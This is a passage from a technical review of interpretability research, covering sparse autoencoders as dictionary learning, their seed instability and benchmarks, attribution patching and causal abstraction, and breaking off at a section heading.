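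Given this geometry, if an autoencoder has discovered meaningful structure, its cone should contain the directions of the human concepts, or come close to them, and a few atoms should be enough to rebuild each one. Rocchi–Henry and colleagues measure this with coverage, the squared length of the best approximations divided by the squared length of the human directions. A penalty favours approximations that use few atoms. Without the penalty, the direction (0, 1) in the example has a coverage of ½. A second measure, R², shows how well a linear regression predicts the bottleneck model's concept activations from the autoencoder's codes. Other measures compare individual atoms with individual concepts. The researchers treat the human concepts as ones that people find plausible, not as the truth about the network.

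They tested three image networks on ImageNet and on CUB, a set of bird photographs with labelled attributes. As a check, they compared trained autoencoders with untrained ones whose weights were random.

| Network and data | Coverage, trained | Coverage, untrained | R², trained | R², untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, birds | 0.24 | 0.66 | 0.97 | 0.86 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.19 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
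| ViT, birds | 0.26 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| ViT, ImageNet | 0.01 | 0.91 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| DINOv2, birds | 0.28 | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| DINOv2, ImageNet | 0.03 | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.27 |

The untrained autoencoders had much higher coverage in every case. Rocchi–Henry and colleagues explain that random atoms are more spread out, so their cone is larger. In the plane, for example, four atoms pointing up, down, left and right can produce any point, so they cover any set of human concepts perfectly. This explanation is convincing, but it means high coverage is not evidence of meaningful concepts. Coverage is also the most direct measure of containment, so the experiments do not support the central prediction.

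The other measures are more informative. Trained autoencoders had higher R² in all six cases, and their atoms were better aligned with the human concepts. Replacing the human concepts with a randomly initialised bottleneck model lowered R² from 0.96 to 0.71, so the measure is sensitive to human labels. In a separate study of huskies and wolves, only a small subset of atoms strongly resembled any given human concept.

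The practical advice is less well supported. Rocchi–Henry and colleagues recommend about three atoms per activation dimension and report that coverage levels off beyond that. But in their results for ViT on ImageNet, coverage rises from 0.04 with four atoms per dimension to 0.76 with eight. Their ranking of autoencoder types also differs between two experiments that both used ResNet-50 and the bird data. In one, BatchTopK had the highest coverage of the six types and the plain type came fifth. In the other, the plain type came first and BatchTopK fourth.

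Comparing the two cones is also problematic because their vectors serve different purposes. An autoencoder uses its atoms to reconstruct activations, whereas a bottleneck model only uses its concept vectors to detect whether a concept is present, by multiplying them with an activation. Kindermans and colleagues had drawn the same distinction for the weights of single units.

Suppose the human concepts are the atoms (1, 0) and (1, 1), and an autoencoder has found both. The codes for an activation (a₁, a₂) are a₁ − a₂ and a₂, so the detectors are (1, −1) and (0, 1). Both detectors lie outside the cone of the atoms. Coverage is only ½, even though the autoencoder has recovered both concepts perfectly.

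R² avoids this problem because it compares how the two models respond to the same pictures. But a regression on thousands of codes can predict well even when the codes come from random weights. For DINOv2 on the bird data, training raised R² by only 0.05.

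## Sparse autoencoders as dictionary learning, 2021–2026

Fel and colleagues (2023) treat the sparse autoencoder (SAE) as a form of matrix factorisation, like clustering and NMF. SAEs have since become a standard tool for studying language models. The underlying technique, dictionary learning, is decades older, and its theory already described when an algorithm can and can't find the true dictionary. SAEs are therefore a good test of whether an old framework helps people who adopt it for a new purpose.

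### From image patches to language models

In 1996, Bruno Olshausen and David Field looked for atoms that could reproduce small patches of natural photographs with only a few active at a time. Their algorithm learned atoms that looked like short edges at particular places and angles, much like the patterns that cells in the visual cortex respond to. Finding the codes for a given dictionary became known as sparse coding. Dictionary learning finds the dictionary too, usually by alternating between computing the best codes for the current dictionary and improving the dictionary for those codes.

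*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) cites two early uses of dictionary learning on language. Arora and colleagues (2018) argued that the vector for an ambiguous word such as "tie" is roughly a weighted sum of vectors for its senses, and used sparse coding to find those sense vectors. Yun and colleagues (2021) applied dictionary learning to the activations of BERT, an early transformer, and described each activation as a linear superposition of factors.

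*From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) traces the name "sparse autoencoder" (SAE) to 2011 work by Andrew Ng and others, and Makhzani and Frey introduced the popular TopK variant in 2014. In 2023, Cunningham et al. and a team at Anthropic trained SAEs on small language models and found features for things like DNA sequences and legal terminology. In 2024, the Anthropic team trained them on Claude 3 Sonnet, and researchers at OpenAI trained them on GPT-4.

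An SAE turns an activation x into a code z and then back into an approximation x̂:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Training minimises the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the codes and λ sets the penalty for using them. The columns of W_dec are the atoms. TopK SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the k largest codes. BatchTopK applies the limit to a batch of inputs as a whole, and JumpReLU learns a threshold for each code.

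Classical sparse coding also assumes that each activation is a sparse weighted sum of atoms, and it often minimises the same expression. The main difference is that a classical algorithm searches for the best z for each x separately, while an SAE computes z for every x with one simple formula. This makes SAEs fast enough for dictionaries with tens of millions of atoms, and researchers can train them with the same software as any other network.

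### Superposition

Neurons in language models are often polysemantic, meaning they respond to many unrelated inputs. According to the superposition hypothesis, which Elhage and colleagues set out in 2022, this happens because a model represents more features than it has dimensions. Each feature has its own direction, and the directions overlap, which causes little interference if only a few features are active at once.

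Suppose a layer with two dimensions stores three features as directions of length 1, spaced 120 degrees apart. The dot product of any two of them is −½. If only the first feature is active, with strength 1, the dot products of the activation with the three directions are 1, −½ and −½, and a ReLU removes the negative values. All three features can be read this way, but not by looking at the two neurons one at a time. If language models store features like this, dictionary learning is a natural way to look for the directions.

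In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) tested the hypothesis on a language model whose features they knew. They trained a five-layer model on children's stories. Each of its MLP layers, the blocks of neurons that alternate with attention, had 8,192 neurons, and only eight could be active at once. Each of the 20 neurons they inspected responded to a recognisable concept, such as loud sounds.

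They then trained an ordinary layer of 1,024 neurons to imitate one of these sparse layers. Each sparse neuron corresponded mainly to about 20 neurons in the smaller layer, and each neuron in the smaller layer corresponded mainly to about 150 sparse ones. One neuron in the smaller layer combined body parts, verbs after "they" and expressions of time. This is what the hypothesis predicts when a layer has to store more features than it has neurons. But the researchers had built sparse features into the original layer, so the experiment doesn't show that ordinary models have such features.

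### One-pass encoders and full inference

In the example with three directions, suppose the first two features are both active with strength 1. The activation's dot products with the three directions are ½, ½ and −1, so the codes after the ReLU are ½, ½ and 0 instead of the correct 1, 1 and 0.

Different encoder weights can't fix this. To read the first feature correctly at every strength when it is alone, its encoder row must have a dot product of 1 with the first direction, and its bias must be zero. To stay correct when the second or third feature is also active, the row must have a dot product of 0 with each of those directions. But the three directions add up to zero, so the three dot products must also add up to zero, while these requirements make them add up to 1.

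A search over codes finds the right one, because every other non-negative code that reproduces the activation has a larger sum. ISTA, a standard sparse-coding algorithm, searches in steps. With a suitable step size, its first step has the same form as an SAE's encoder. Later steps apply the same calculation to the part of the activation that the current code leaves unexplained. If the penalty is negligible, the code's two values go from ½ to ¾ to ⅞ and approach 1.

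In *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), O'Neill and colleagues proved the general result that an encoder made of a linear map and a simple nonlinearity cannot always find the best codes, even where sparse coding can. Researchers call the shortfall the amortisation gap because, as *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) explains, an SAE replaces a separate search for each activation with one learned encoder. The trade-off was familiar from 2010, when Gregor and LeCun turned several ISTA steps into a network with learned weights to make sparse coding faster.

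Matching pursuit, which Mallat and Zhang introduced in 1993, is another way to search. It picks the atom that best matches the unexplained part of the activation, subtracts that atom's contribution and repeats. In the example, it could set the first feature to ½, then the second to ¾, and then raise the first to ⅞. MP-SAE, a recent sparse autoencoder variant, uses this procedure as its encoder.

In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) measured the gap on synthetic activations with 768 dimensions and about 60 active atoms each. With 3,072 atoms in total, a ReLU SAE learned the dictionary almost perfectly, but its codes had a correlation of only 0.83 with the true ones. Recomputing the codes with FISTA, a faster version of ISTA, raised this to 0.98. With 12,288 atoms, a TopK SAE learned a poor dictionary. Its codes had a correlation of 0.02 with the true ones, and recomputing them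 made no difference.

*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) also found that better codes do not make up for a bad dictionary. Running FISTA on a trained SAE's dictionary still left a large gap, while using FISTA throughout training gave near-perfect results. This suggests that one-pass encoders hurt results mostly during training, when their inaccurate codes lead to bad dictionary updates.

Choi and colleagues therefore built a method, ConSDL, that runs FISTA before every update. Most of its parts came from the older literature, but they needed changes to work on real activations. With plain sparse coding, 9,767 of the 12,288 atoms in a dictionary trained on the language model Pythia-160M never became active. Refitting the non-zero codes without the sparsity penalty solved that problem. Adding a penalty on similar atoms that are active together removed thousands of duplicates.

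### Conditions for recovering the true features

Donoho and Elad showed in 2003 that, for a known dictionary, a code is guaranteed to be the sparsest one if it uses fewer than (1 + 1/μ)/2 atoms, where μ is the largest absolute cosine similarity between any two atoms. Superposition makes this condition hard to meet, because a space cannot hold more perpendicular directions than it has dimensions. For 12,288 atoms in 768 dimensions, μ is at least 0.035, so even the best possible dictionary guarantees this only up to 14 active atoms. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, report that TopK SAEs commonly use 32 to 150.

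Compressed sensing, a theory from 2006, gives a less strict condition for random dictionaries. If k of the m atoms are active, a full search should find the codes when there are more than roughly 2k ln(m/k) dimensions. The factor of 2 comes from the experiments in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*.

This formula helps explain why synthetic tests of SAEs disagree. The largest dictionary in Choi and colleagues' tests needs about 640 dimensions and has 768. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used 3,200 atoms with about 20 active, which needs about 200 dimensions, but gave the SAEs only 100. Three of the four SAE types found almost none of the true atoms, although they explained about two-thirds of the variance. The paper presents this as a failure at the SAE's core task, but with only 100 dimensions, even a full search for the codes is not guaranteed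 to succeed.

The task's difficulty cannot be the whole explanation, because the fourth type, TopK, found 99.9% of the atoms. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real data, TopK found 43% and the other three types found 7–9%, mostly the common ones. The explained variance was 0.71 for all four types, so it did not show how many true features an SAE had found.

These conditions apply to finding codes when the dictionary is already known. Learning the dictionary as well requires more assumptions, such as enough data and a starting point close to the true atoms. Nobody can check whether the starting point is close to the true atoms in a language model.

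### Dictionaries that change with the random seed

A number called the seed determines the random weights from which an SAE starts training. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in their seeds. SAEs with 131,000 codes, trained on one layer of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features across seeds. TopK SAEs varied more than ReLU SAEs, even at the same sparsity. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives one useful way to decompose activations, rather than a complete list of the features a model uses.

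The variation may matter less than one would expect from the 30% figure. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) found that features that reappear across seeds account for most of the autoencoder's ability to reconstruct activations and preserve the model's predictions. The unstable features mostly respond to rare surface patterns in the text. Together, the unstable features span similar regions of the activation space in every run, so different seeds seem to produce different axes for the same region.

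*Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) takes a remedy from archetypal analysis, which Cutler and Breiman introduced in 1994, and requires each atom to be a weighted average of real activations. To make this practical, Fel and colleagues first reduce the activations to 32,000 cluster centres, and they recommend a version that lets atoms deviate slightly from these averages. They measured stability by matching the atoms from two runs as closely as possible and averaging the cosine similarities of the pairs. The table gives their results for the image network DINOv2.

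| Method | Variance explained | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| TopK SAE | 89.5% | 0.54 |
| Relaxed archetypal SAE | 89.3% | 0.93 |
| Convex NMF | 55.5% | 0.93 |

The archetypal SAE is as stable as classical factorisation and reconstructs activations as well as a TopK SAE. But part of this stability may come from initialisation. In the published pseudocode, each atom starts at a cluster centre, so runs that share the centres begin with identical dictionaries whatever the seed. The atoms also concentrate in fewer directions than those of a TopK SAE, which makes close matches between runs easier to find.

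A second test suggests that the constraint also helps SAEs find real concepts. Fel and colleagues made collages of four objects and checked whether single codes could detect each object. Archetypal SAEs were right about 95% of the time and TopK SAEs about 82%. The difference matters because, with four objects per collage and 9 to 20 possible objects, always answering "absent" would be right 56% to 80% of the time.

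Choi and colleagues tested their full-inference method on two image models and two small language models, with three seeds for each setting. The average cosine between matched atoms was 0.84, and the average correlation between their codes was 0.78. These figures were 17.6% and 35.9% higher than the average of six SAE types, but only 1.9% and 13.3% higher than the best type on each measure. MP-SAE dictionaries agreed almost as well, but their codes agreed much less. The full-inference method also takes more compute to train, and the researchers did not test it on models with billions of parameters.

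In Choi and colleagues' synthetic tests, methods whose dictionaries agreed more across seeds also recovered more of the true dictionary, with a correlation of 0.90. Agreement between runs still doesn't prove that the features are real, since a method could return the same arbitrary directions every time.

Dhor and Chen (2026), in *Intrinsic Structure*, argue that the ambiguity comes from the SAE objective itself, which depends only on one layer's activations, not on how the model produces or uses them. They instead approximate the changes from layer to layer with a linear map and prove that, under their assumptions, enough data will recover the map's eigenvalues, which do not depend on a choice of axes. But the corresponding directions were worse than principal components at predicting the effects of removing parts of a model. The method also classed two copies of the same architecture, trained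 with different seeds, as different models. Dhor and Chen conclude that the structure they can identify is not interpretable to people.

### One objective for SAEs, transcoders and crosscoders

Two relatives of the SAE use the same kind of sparse code. A transcoder predicts the output of a component, usually an MLP layer, from its input. A crosscoder reconstructs activations from several layers or models with one shared code. In December 2025, Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, wrote all three as one problem, which is to minimise the average of

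‖x_r − W_D σ(W_E x_p)‖²

where σ is the rule that makes the codes sparse, such as ReLU or TopK.

| Method | Input x_p | Target x_r |
|---|---|---|
| SAE | One layer's activation | The same activation |
| Transcoder | The input of an MLP layer | The output of that layer |
| Crosscoder | Activations from several layers or models | The same activations |

Tang and colleagues analyse this objective by assuming that activations are sparse sums of n true features. They then replace the objective with an approximation that counts only inputs with a single active feature. The theorem that justifies this requires each feature to be active at most 1/n of the time. At that limit, the bound on the approximation's error is as large as the worst error on any single input, so the bound is informative only if features are active even less often. Tang and colleagues' benchmark has 1,000 features, each active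 about 1% of the time, which is ten times the limit.

Their first main result is that the problem is biconvex as long as the same features keep activating the same units. With the encoder fixed, any local minimum of the error over decoders is a global minimum, and the same holds for encoders when the decoder is fixed. Classical dictionary learning has the same structure, which is why its algorithms alternate between updating the codes and the dictionary. They also show that when an SAE has more units than there are features, many solutions reach zero error, including some that contain none of the true features.

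The second result concerns spurious partial minima, where changing only the encoder or only the decoder cannot reduce the error, although a better solution exists. Suppose the true features are (1, 0) and (0, 1). One unit responds to both and outputs (½, ½), while the other never activates. The total squared error is 1, and changing either layer alone cannot reduce it. Tang and colleagues prove that such solutions exist for every achievable pattern in which each feature activates exactly one unit and some unit responds to several features. If there are at least as many units as features, such a pattern always leaves at least one unit dead, so the theory explains why dead units occur together with units that respond to several features.

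It doesn't show that training gets stuck at these points, because ordinary training changes both layers at once. In the example, changing both layers together can turn the first unit into one that responds only to (1, 0), without raising the error along the way. The second unit can then learn (0, 1).

Tang and colleagues also use the theory to explain feature absorption, in which a general feature fails to activate because a more specific one has taken over part of its role. For example, a feature for words that start with S may not activate on "short" if "short" has its own feature. They prove that such patterns are possible, but not that training favours them. A simpler explanation is the sparsity penalty, since representing "short" with separate general and specific features takes two active codes, while an atom that combines both takes only one.

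They derive a remedy called feature anchoring, which adds a penalty that pulls some of the encoder and decoder vectors towards directions the researcher already knows. They tested it on synthetic data with 1,000 features, counting only features they had not used as anchors. The share of these features recovered rose from 84.9% to 87.6% for TopK SAEs, from 23.6% to 25.1% for transcoders and from 56.4% to 57.7% for crosscoders. It stayed at zero for ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs, although their closest matches improved slightly.

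An experiment on image embeddings from the model CLIP used class averages as a stand-in for the true features, with the averages of 30 ImageNet classes as anchors. Recovery rose from zero to about 24%. CLIP embeddings share a large common component, which could explain some of this gain, since moving atoms towards the 30 anchors may also bring them closer to the other class averages.

The unification did produce a method, anchoring, which works with all three kinds of model because they share the same two matrices. Its gains are small where the ground truth is known, and it requires labelled examples, which SAEs were supposed to make unnecessary. The theory also gives a reason for resampling, which resets dead units during training, but Anthropic's researchers had already introduced it in 2023.

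### Probing and steering against simple baselines

A probe is a classifier that predicts a property of a text from a model's activations. Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether probes work better on SAE codes than on the activations themselves. For each of 113 yes-or-no classification datasets, such as one for recognising front-page headlines, they used validation data to choose the best of five standard methods, including logistic regression. They then repeated the choice with SAE probes added to the candidates and compared the two chosen methods on test data.

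With plenty of balanced data, adding SAE probes made the results slightly worse. This is unsurprising, because SAE codes are computed from the activations and so cannot contain information the activations lack. Codes that match human concepts might still help a probe learn from few or poor examples. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore tested SAE probes with as few as two training examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, and test data that differed from the training data, but found no consistent advantage in any of these conditions.

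They did find a use for the readable features, by asking a language model to rank the SAE features in a probe by relevance. In a probe for the phrase "living room", it ranked a feature for scientific equipment last. Dropping the less relevant features improved performance on unfamiliar data in two of three tasks. But *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports that the apparent advantages of SAEs kept disappearing when the researchers looked for stronger baselines.

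Google DeepMind's interpretability team once named scaling SAEs to larger models as one of its two main goals. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on that team reported that SAEs did worse than linear probes at detecting harmful intent in unfamiliar prompts. Because of this and parallel work, the team made basic SAE research a lower priority.

Steering means changing a model's activations to change what it writes. The benchmark *AxBench* (Wu et al., 2025) tests how well different methods get a model to include a given concept while following an instruction. Simple methods beat SAEs, and prompting the model to include the concept worked best. Jørgensen and Hansen reply in *Steering LLMs?* (2026) that the benchmark used poorly chosen and poorly labelled SAE features. When they used labelled data to select and name the features, SAEs performed almost as well as LoRA, which trains a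 small set of additional weights. This shows that SAEs contain useful steering directions, but finding them took the same kind of supervision that the competing methods use.

Defenders of SAEs can also point to tasks that simple probes do not cover. Kantamneni and colleagues list three earlier successes: finding and removing bias in classifiers, identifying faulty features in a model trained on human preferences, and stopping a model from writing regular expressions when labelled data were scarce. But they note that each study covers a single example and that the baselines vary in quality. Barez and colleagues recommend SAEs for exploring which features exist, and supervised methods when the researcher already knows the concept. On that view, the probing tests evaluated SAEs on tasks where we should expect supervised methods to win.

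### Benchmarks and random baselines

Karvonen and colleagues' *SAEBench* (2025) combines tests of SAEs, including probing, automatic interpretation, unlearning and absorption. Barez and colleagues cite it for the finding that better reconstruction at the same sparsity does not reliably improve performance on practical tasks. Other researchers now use *SAEBench* to test new SAEs, so it passes the adoption test, though it draws little on dictionary-learning theory.

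*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that SAEBench scores hardly depended on the amount of training data. For one SAE on Gemma 2 2B, training on a hundredth of the data lowered the interpretability score only from 0.712 to 0.703 and single-feature probe accuracy from 0.805 to 0.756. SAEs with similar scores may still have learned different features, a caveat the paper includes in its subtitle.

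Korznikov and colleagues compared trained SAEs with partly random ones. They froze the atoms at their random starting values in one version, froze the encoder in another, and in a third required each atom to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value. These baselines came close to the trained SAEs on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and probing (0.69 against 0.72), and matched them on editing facts (0.73 against 0.72).

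The tests, which resemble the randomisation checks that Adebayo and colleagues introduced for heatmaps in 2018, show that high scores are weak evidence that an SAE has found a model's true features. But the third baseline, which matched trained SAEs on interpretability, was not purely random, because a cosine of 0.8 leaves 36% of each atom's squared length free to adapt to the data.

### Transcoders and the model with known features

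Barez and colleagues report that transcoders do at least as well as SAEs in published comparisons. The sparse model of Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina allows a stricter test, because each MLP output is the sum of eight known vectors. They trained an SAE on the outputs of one layer and a transcoder to predict those outputs from the layer's inputs. Both had 8,192 atoms and eight active codes, like the layer itself.

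The cosine similarity between each true vector and the transcoder's closest atom averaged 0.709, compared with 0.465 for the SAE. The transcoder's reconstruction error was about a quarter of the SAE's. The transcoder also did better at other sparsity levels and with BatchTopK.

Korznikov and colleagues consider the result surprising because the SAE receives its target as input and so seems to have the easier task. They attribute the result to the transcoder's objective, since a transcoder has to reproduce what the layer does, whereas an SAE can reconstruct the layer's output with convenient vectors that the layer never uses.

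The amortisation gap may be another reason. In this model, a linear map and a cutoff determine which neurons are active. A transcoder's encoder has the same form, so it can compute the right codes in one pass. The SAE's input is only the sum of the eight vectors, and its encoder must infer which of the 8,192 produced that sum, which a one-pass encoder does badly.

Full inference might do much better, since the compressed-sensing formula gives a requirement of about 110 dimensions and the layer has 256. Adding a method like ConSDL to the comparison would show how much of the gap comes from the encoder and how much from the objective. If most of the gap comes from the encoder, transcoders should have a smaller advantage in ordinary models, where the true features need not follow such a simple rule.

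In Tang and colleagues' benchmark, by contrast, transcoders recover far fewer features than TopK SAEs. This does not directly contradict the result from the sparse model, because the benchmark compares the encoder's vectors with the true input directions, while the test on the sparse model compares output vectors.

### Known weaknesses and early warnings

Several faults of SAEs were documented before 2023. Statisticians knew that penalising the size of codes makes them too small. For example, if the true code is 1, minimising (1 − z)² + λz gives z = 1 − λ/2. SAE researchers addressed this in 2024 with new encoders, and Choi and colleagues used a refitting step that statisticians had described in 2007. Schnass and Vandergheynst had also shown in 2008 that overlapping atoms can make different codes produce the same output.

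The clearest early warning about SAEs themselves is O'Neill and colleagues' proof from November 2024, which came before the main negative results of 2025. However, the proof concerns the accuracy of codes and does not predict that dictionaries will change with the random seed. Fel and colleagues had measured the instability of concept dictionaries in 2023, for PCA, K-means and NMF. Tang and colleagues, and separately Dhor and Chen, explained the instability of SAEs theoretically, but only after Paulo and Belrose had shown it in published experiments.

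The disappointing results in probing and steering are a separate matter, because recovery theorems establish when an algorithm can find the true atoms, not whether those atoms help with a task. Even a perfect dictionary might perform worse than logistic regression on a concept for which labels exist. In line with this, Choi and colleagues' dictionaries were more consistent than those of ordinary SAEs, but probes that used them performed about the same.

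## Frameworks that span attribution and mechanistic interpretability, 2021–2026

A learned dictionary lists directions that a model may use, but doesn't show which of them affect the output. To find out, researchers in mechanistic interpretability change internal activations and measure what happens. Since 2023 they have made these experiments much faster with gradient methods that attribution researchers had developed to score pixels and words. They didn't need a unifying theory to borrow these methods. The most developed of the theories that cover both fields, causal abstraction, has led to a method that many researchers use. In its most general form, though, causal abstraction can match almost any network to almost any algorithm.

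### Patching with gradients

Activation patching uses two prompts, one clean and one corrupted. In the indirect object identification (IOI) task, the clean prompt might be "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", which a language model should complete with "Mary". In the corrupted prompt Mary gives the drink, so the answer is "John". The researcher runs the model on the clean prompt but replaces one component's activation with its value from the corrupted run. If the model's preference for "Mary" drops, that component helped to produce the answer.

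The method is slow because every component needs its own run. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* gives the number of runs as about nk for n prompts and k components, and *Beyond Patching* (2026) reports roughly 10,000 connections between components even in GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019.

Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed in 2023, estimates all these effects together. Let L(a) be the output measure as a function of one activation a. A first-order Taylor expansion around the clean value gives

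L(a_corrupted) − L(a_clean) ≈ (a_corrupted − a_clean) · ∂L/∂a

with the derivative taken in the clean run. One backward pass supplies the derivative for every component. As *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) notes, the whole procedure takes two forward passes and one backward pass, instead of some 10,000 forward passes for the connections in GPT-2 Small. If the corrupted activation is zero, the estimate is gradient × input with its sign reversed, applied inside the network.

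Attribution patching also has the known defects of gradient × input. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023), Syed and colleagues extended the method to single connections and found only a weak relationship between the estimates and the true patching effects (R² = 0.27). The line of best fit had a slope of 0.53, from which they conclude that the method makes effects look about twice as large as they are. The slope alone doesn't support this, because a weak correlation also flattens the line, and the two figures together imply that both sets of scores had almost the same spread. The outliers are better evidence of overestimation, because the output for these connections levelled off as the activation moved towards its corrupted value, so the initial gradient overestimated the effect.

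Hanna and colleagues' repair, EAP-IG, averages the gradient as integrated gradients does, but between the input vectors for the corrupted and clean prompts. The table shows the effect for three simple outputs. In the first two, a falls from 2 to 0. In the third, a and b are both 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run, and the researcher patches only a.

| Output | True effect of patching a | Attribution patching | EAP-IG |
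|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(a − 1) | −1 | −2 | −1 |
| min(a, 1) | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| a × b | −1 | −1 | −½ |

Averaging corrects the overshoot in the first row and the missed effect in the second, where the output has levelled off. It makes the estimate worse in the third row, because activation patching leaves b at 1 while EAP-IG moves the whole input, so b falls too. The EAP-IG scores for a and b add up to the total change of −1, as completeness requires, but the true patching effects add up to −2. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025), which uses EAP-IG for all its circuits, describes it as the more accurate approximation to activation patching. That may be true of typical language models, but the method doesn't guarantee it.

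Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) offered a second repair. Attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between words, multiplies activations together. Gradient × input credits each factor of a product with the full output, so the credits for two factors add up to twice the output. AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues introduced in 2024, halves each factor's credit, much as the product rule in the 2016 version of DeepLIFT did, and adds a rule for the softmax function that sets the attention weights. In 2025, RelP replaced the gradient in attribution patching with LRP's coefficients. In Ancona and colleagues' 2017 framework, this keeps the difference in activations and changes the slope. RelP's developers reported that it matched activation patching much more closely than the plain gradient did, especially for MLP layer outputs.

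These transfers are the best evidence for Zhang and colleagues' 2025 argument that work on inputs and work on components use the same techniques. They also cover data attribution, which scores training examples by their influence on a prediction, and they encourage further borrowing. But they argue from existing methods, without new experiments, and attribution patching, EAP-IG and AttnLRP all predate their paper. The researchers who developed those three methods needed only to notice that an internal activation can take the place of an input.

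### Causal abstraction and distributed alignment search

Patching shows that a component matters, but not what it computes. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) defines an interpretation as a simpler causal model, such as a short algorithm, whose behaviour under intervention matches the network's.

In a standard test case, the network receives two pairs of objects and should answer "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. A natural algorithm checks whether each pair matches, then compares the two results. If the left pair matches and the right does not, the algorithm answers "no". Replacing only the left result with the one from another input, whose left pair does not match, changes the algorithm's answer to "yes" because it now compares two mismatches. If some group of neurons stores the left result, copying their activations from the other input should also change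 the network's answer to "yes".

Researchers call such a swap an interchange intervention. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network gives the answer that the algorithm predicts. The general condition is

τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

where L is the network, H the algorithm, i an intervention on the network and ω(i) the matching intervention on the algorithm. The function τ translates the network's state into the algorithm's variables. Both routes, intervening on the network and then translating, or translating the intervention and running the algorithm, must end in the same place.

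Geiger and colleagues express many methods in this language, including activation patching, causal mediation analysis, concept erasure, sparse autoencoders and activation steering, and they connect it more loosely to LIME and integrated gradients. Some of these methods are easy to translate. Activation patching is already an interchange intervention, and causal mediation analysis corresponds to an algorithm with one variable between input and output. For LIME, the causal model has only an input and an output, so the framework adds nothing about the network's interior.

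The most useful product of causal abstraction is a search method called distributed alignment search (DAS). Networks often spread a variable over several neurons. Suppose p and q are the left and right decisions, and two neurons hold p + q and p − q. Copying either neuron's value from another run changes both decisions. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees puts p and q on separate axes, so either can be swapped without changing the other. DAS learns such a rotation by gradient descent. It swaps coordinates in the rotated space, rotates back, and adjusts the rotation until the network's output agrees with the algorithm's.

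*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS) to replace brute-force search over neurons. It reports perfect alignments between algorithm and network for equality and for lexical entailment (judging whether one word's meaning implies another's). But the entailment variable consisted of smaller representations of the individual words, so the algorithm did not describe everything the network did, despite the perfect score. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) then sped up the method by learning how many dimensions a variable occupies, and applied it to the language model Alpaca.

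DAS needs an algorithm that predicts the right output after each swap to train its rotation, and causal abstraction supplied that idea. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes DAS as activation patching in a transformed basis, which suggests that someone could have found it by another route, but patching alone provides no training target. Geiger and colleagues had applied causal abstraction to neural networks by 2021, so the credit belongs to the framework's original definition rather than to the later list of special cases. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) also credits causal abstraction with contributions to model distillation and to a way of fine-tuning a model's representations.

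### The triviality theorem

DAS allows only rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction does not require this. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens when the map from activations to the algorithm's variables can be any invertible function. They proved that any algorithm for a task then abstracts any network that meets five conditions:

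- The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for texts and digital images.
- Every layer gives different inputs different activations.
- Every layer has some activation that leads to each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

The proof relies on the fact that an unrestricted map can act as a lookup table. Each hidden state identifies its input, and for any output the algorithm requires, some hidden state produces it. The map can therefore send each combination of swapped coordinates to a hidden state that produces the required output. Sutter and colleagues call this an extreme form of overfitting.

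They also learned such maps in practice. On the two-pair task, DAS's rotations matched a small network well in its early layers but much worse in the third. With non-linear maps, this difference disappeared, so the finding about where the network stores its variables depended on the choice of map. With the most complex maps, even untrained networks reached more than 80%.

The IOI experiments used Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints from throughout training. The algorithm's one internal variable recorded which of the two names was repeated. Non-linear maps reached 100% accuracy on randomly initialised models of every size tested, from 31 to 410 million parameters. The largest model began to learn the task at around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map gave near-perfect scores at every checkpoint. Before a model learned the task, then, most of the computation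 must have been in the map. The theorem does not cover the results on untrained models, because those models violate its fifth condition.

The theorem guarantees only that a map exists. One algorithm for the two-pair task, which copies the first object before deciding, stayed near 50% with every map tried. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their non-linear map was too small. In another IOI experiment, the learned map failed on test sentences that used different names from the training sentences.

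The high scores on untrained networks are the same kind of failure that Adebayo and colleagues' randomisation tests found in heatmaps. The theorem also provides the clearest example in this history of a framework with too much freedom, because it shows that the choice of alignment map alone can be enough to make an explanation fit a network.

### Linear maps, generalisation and parasite features

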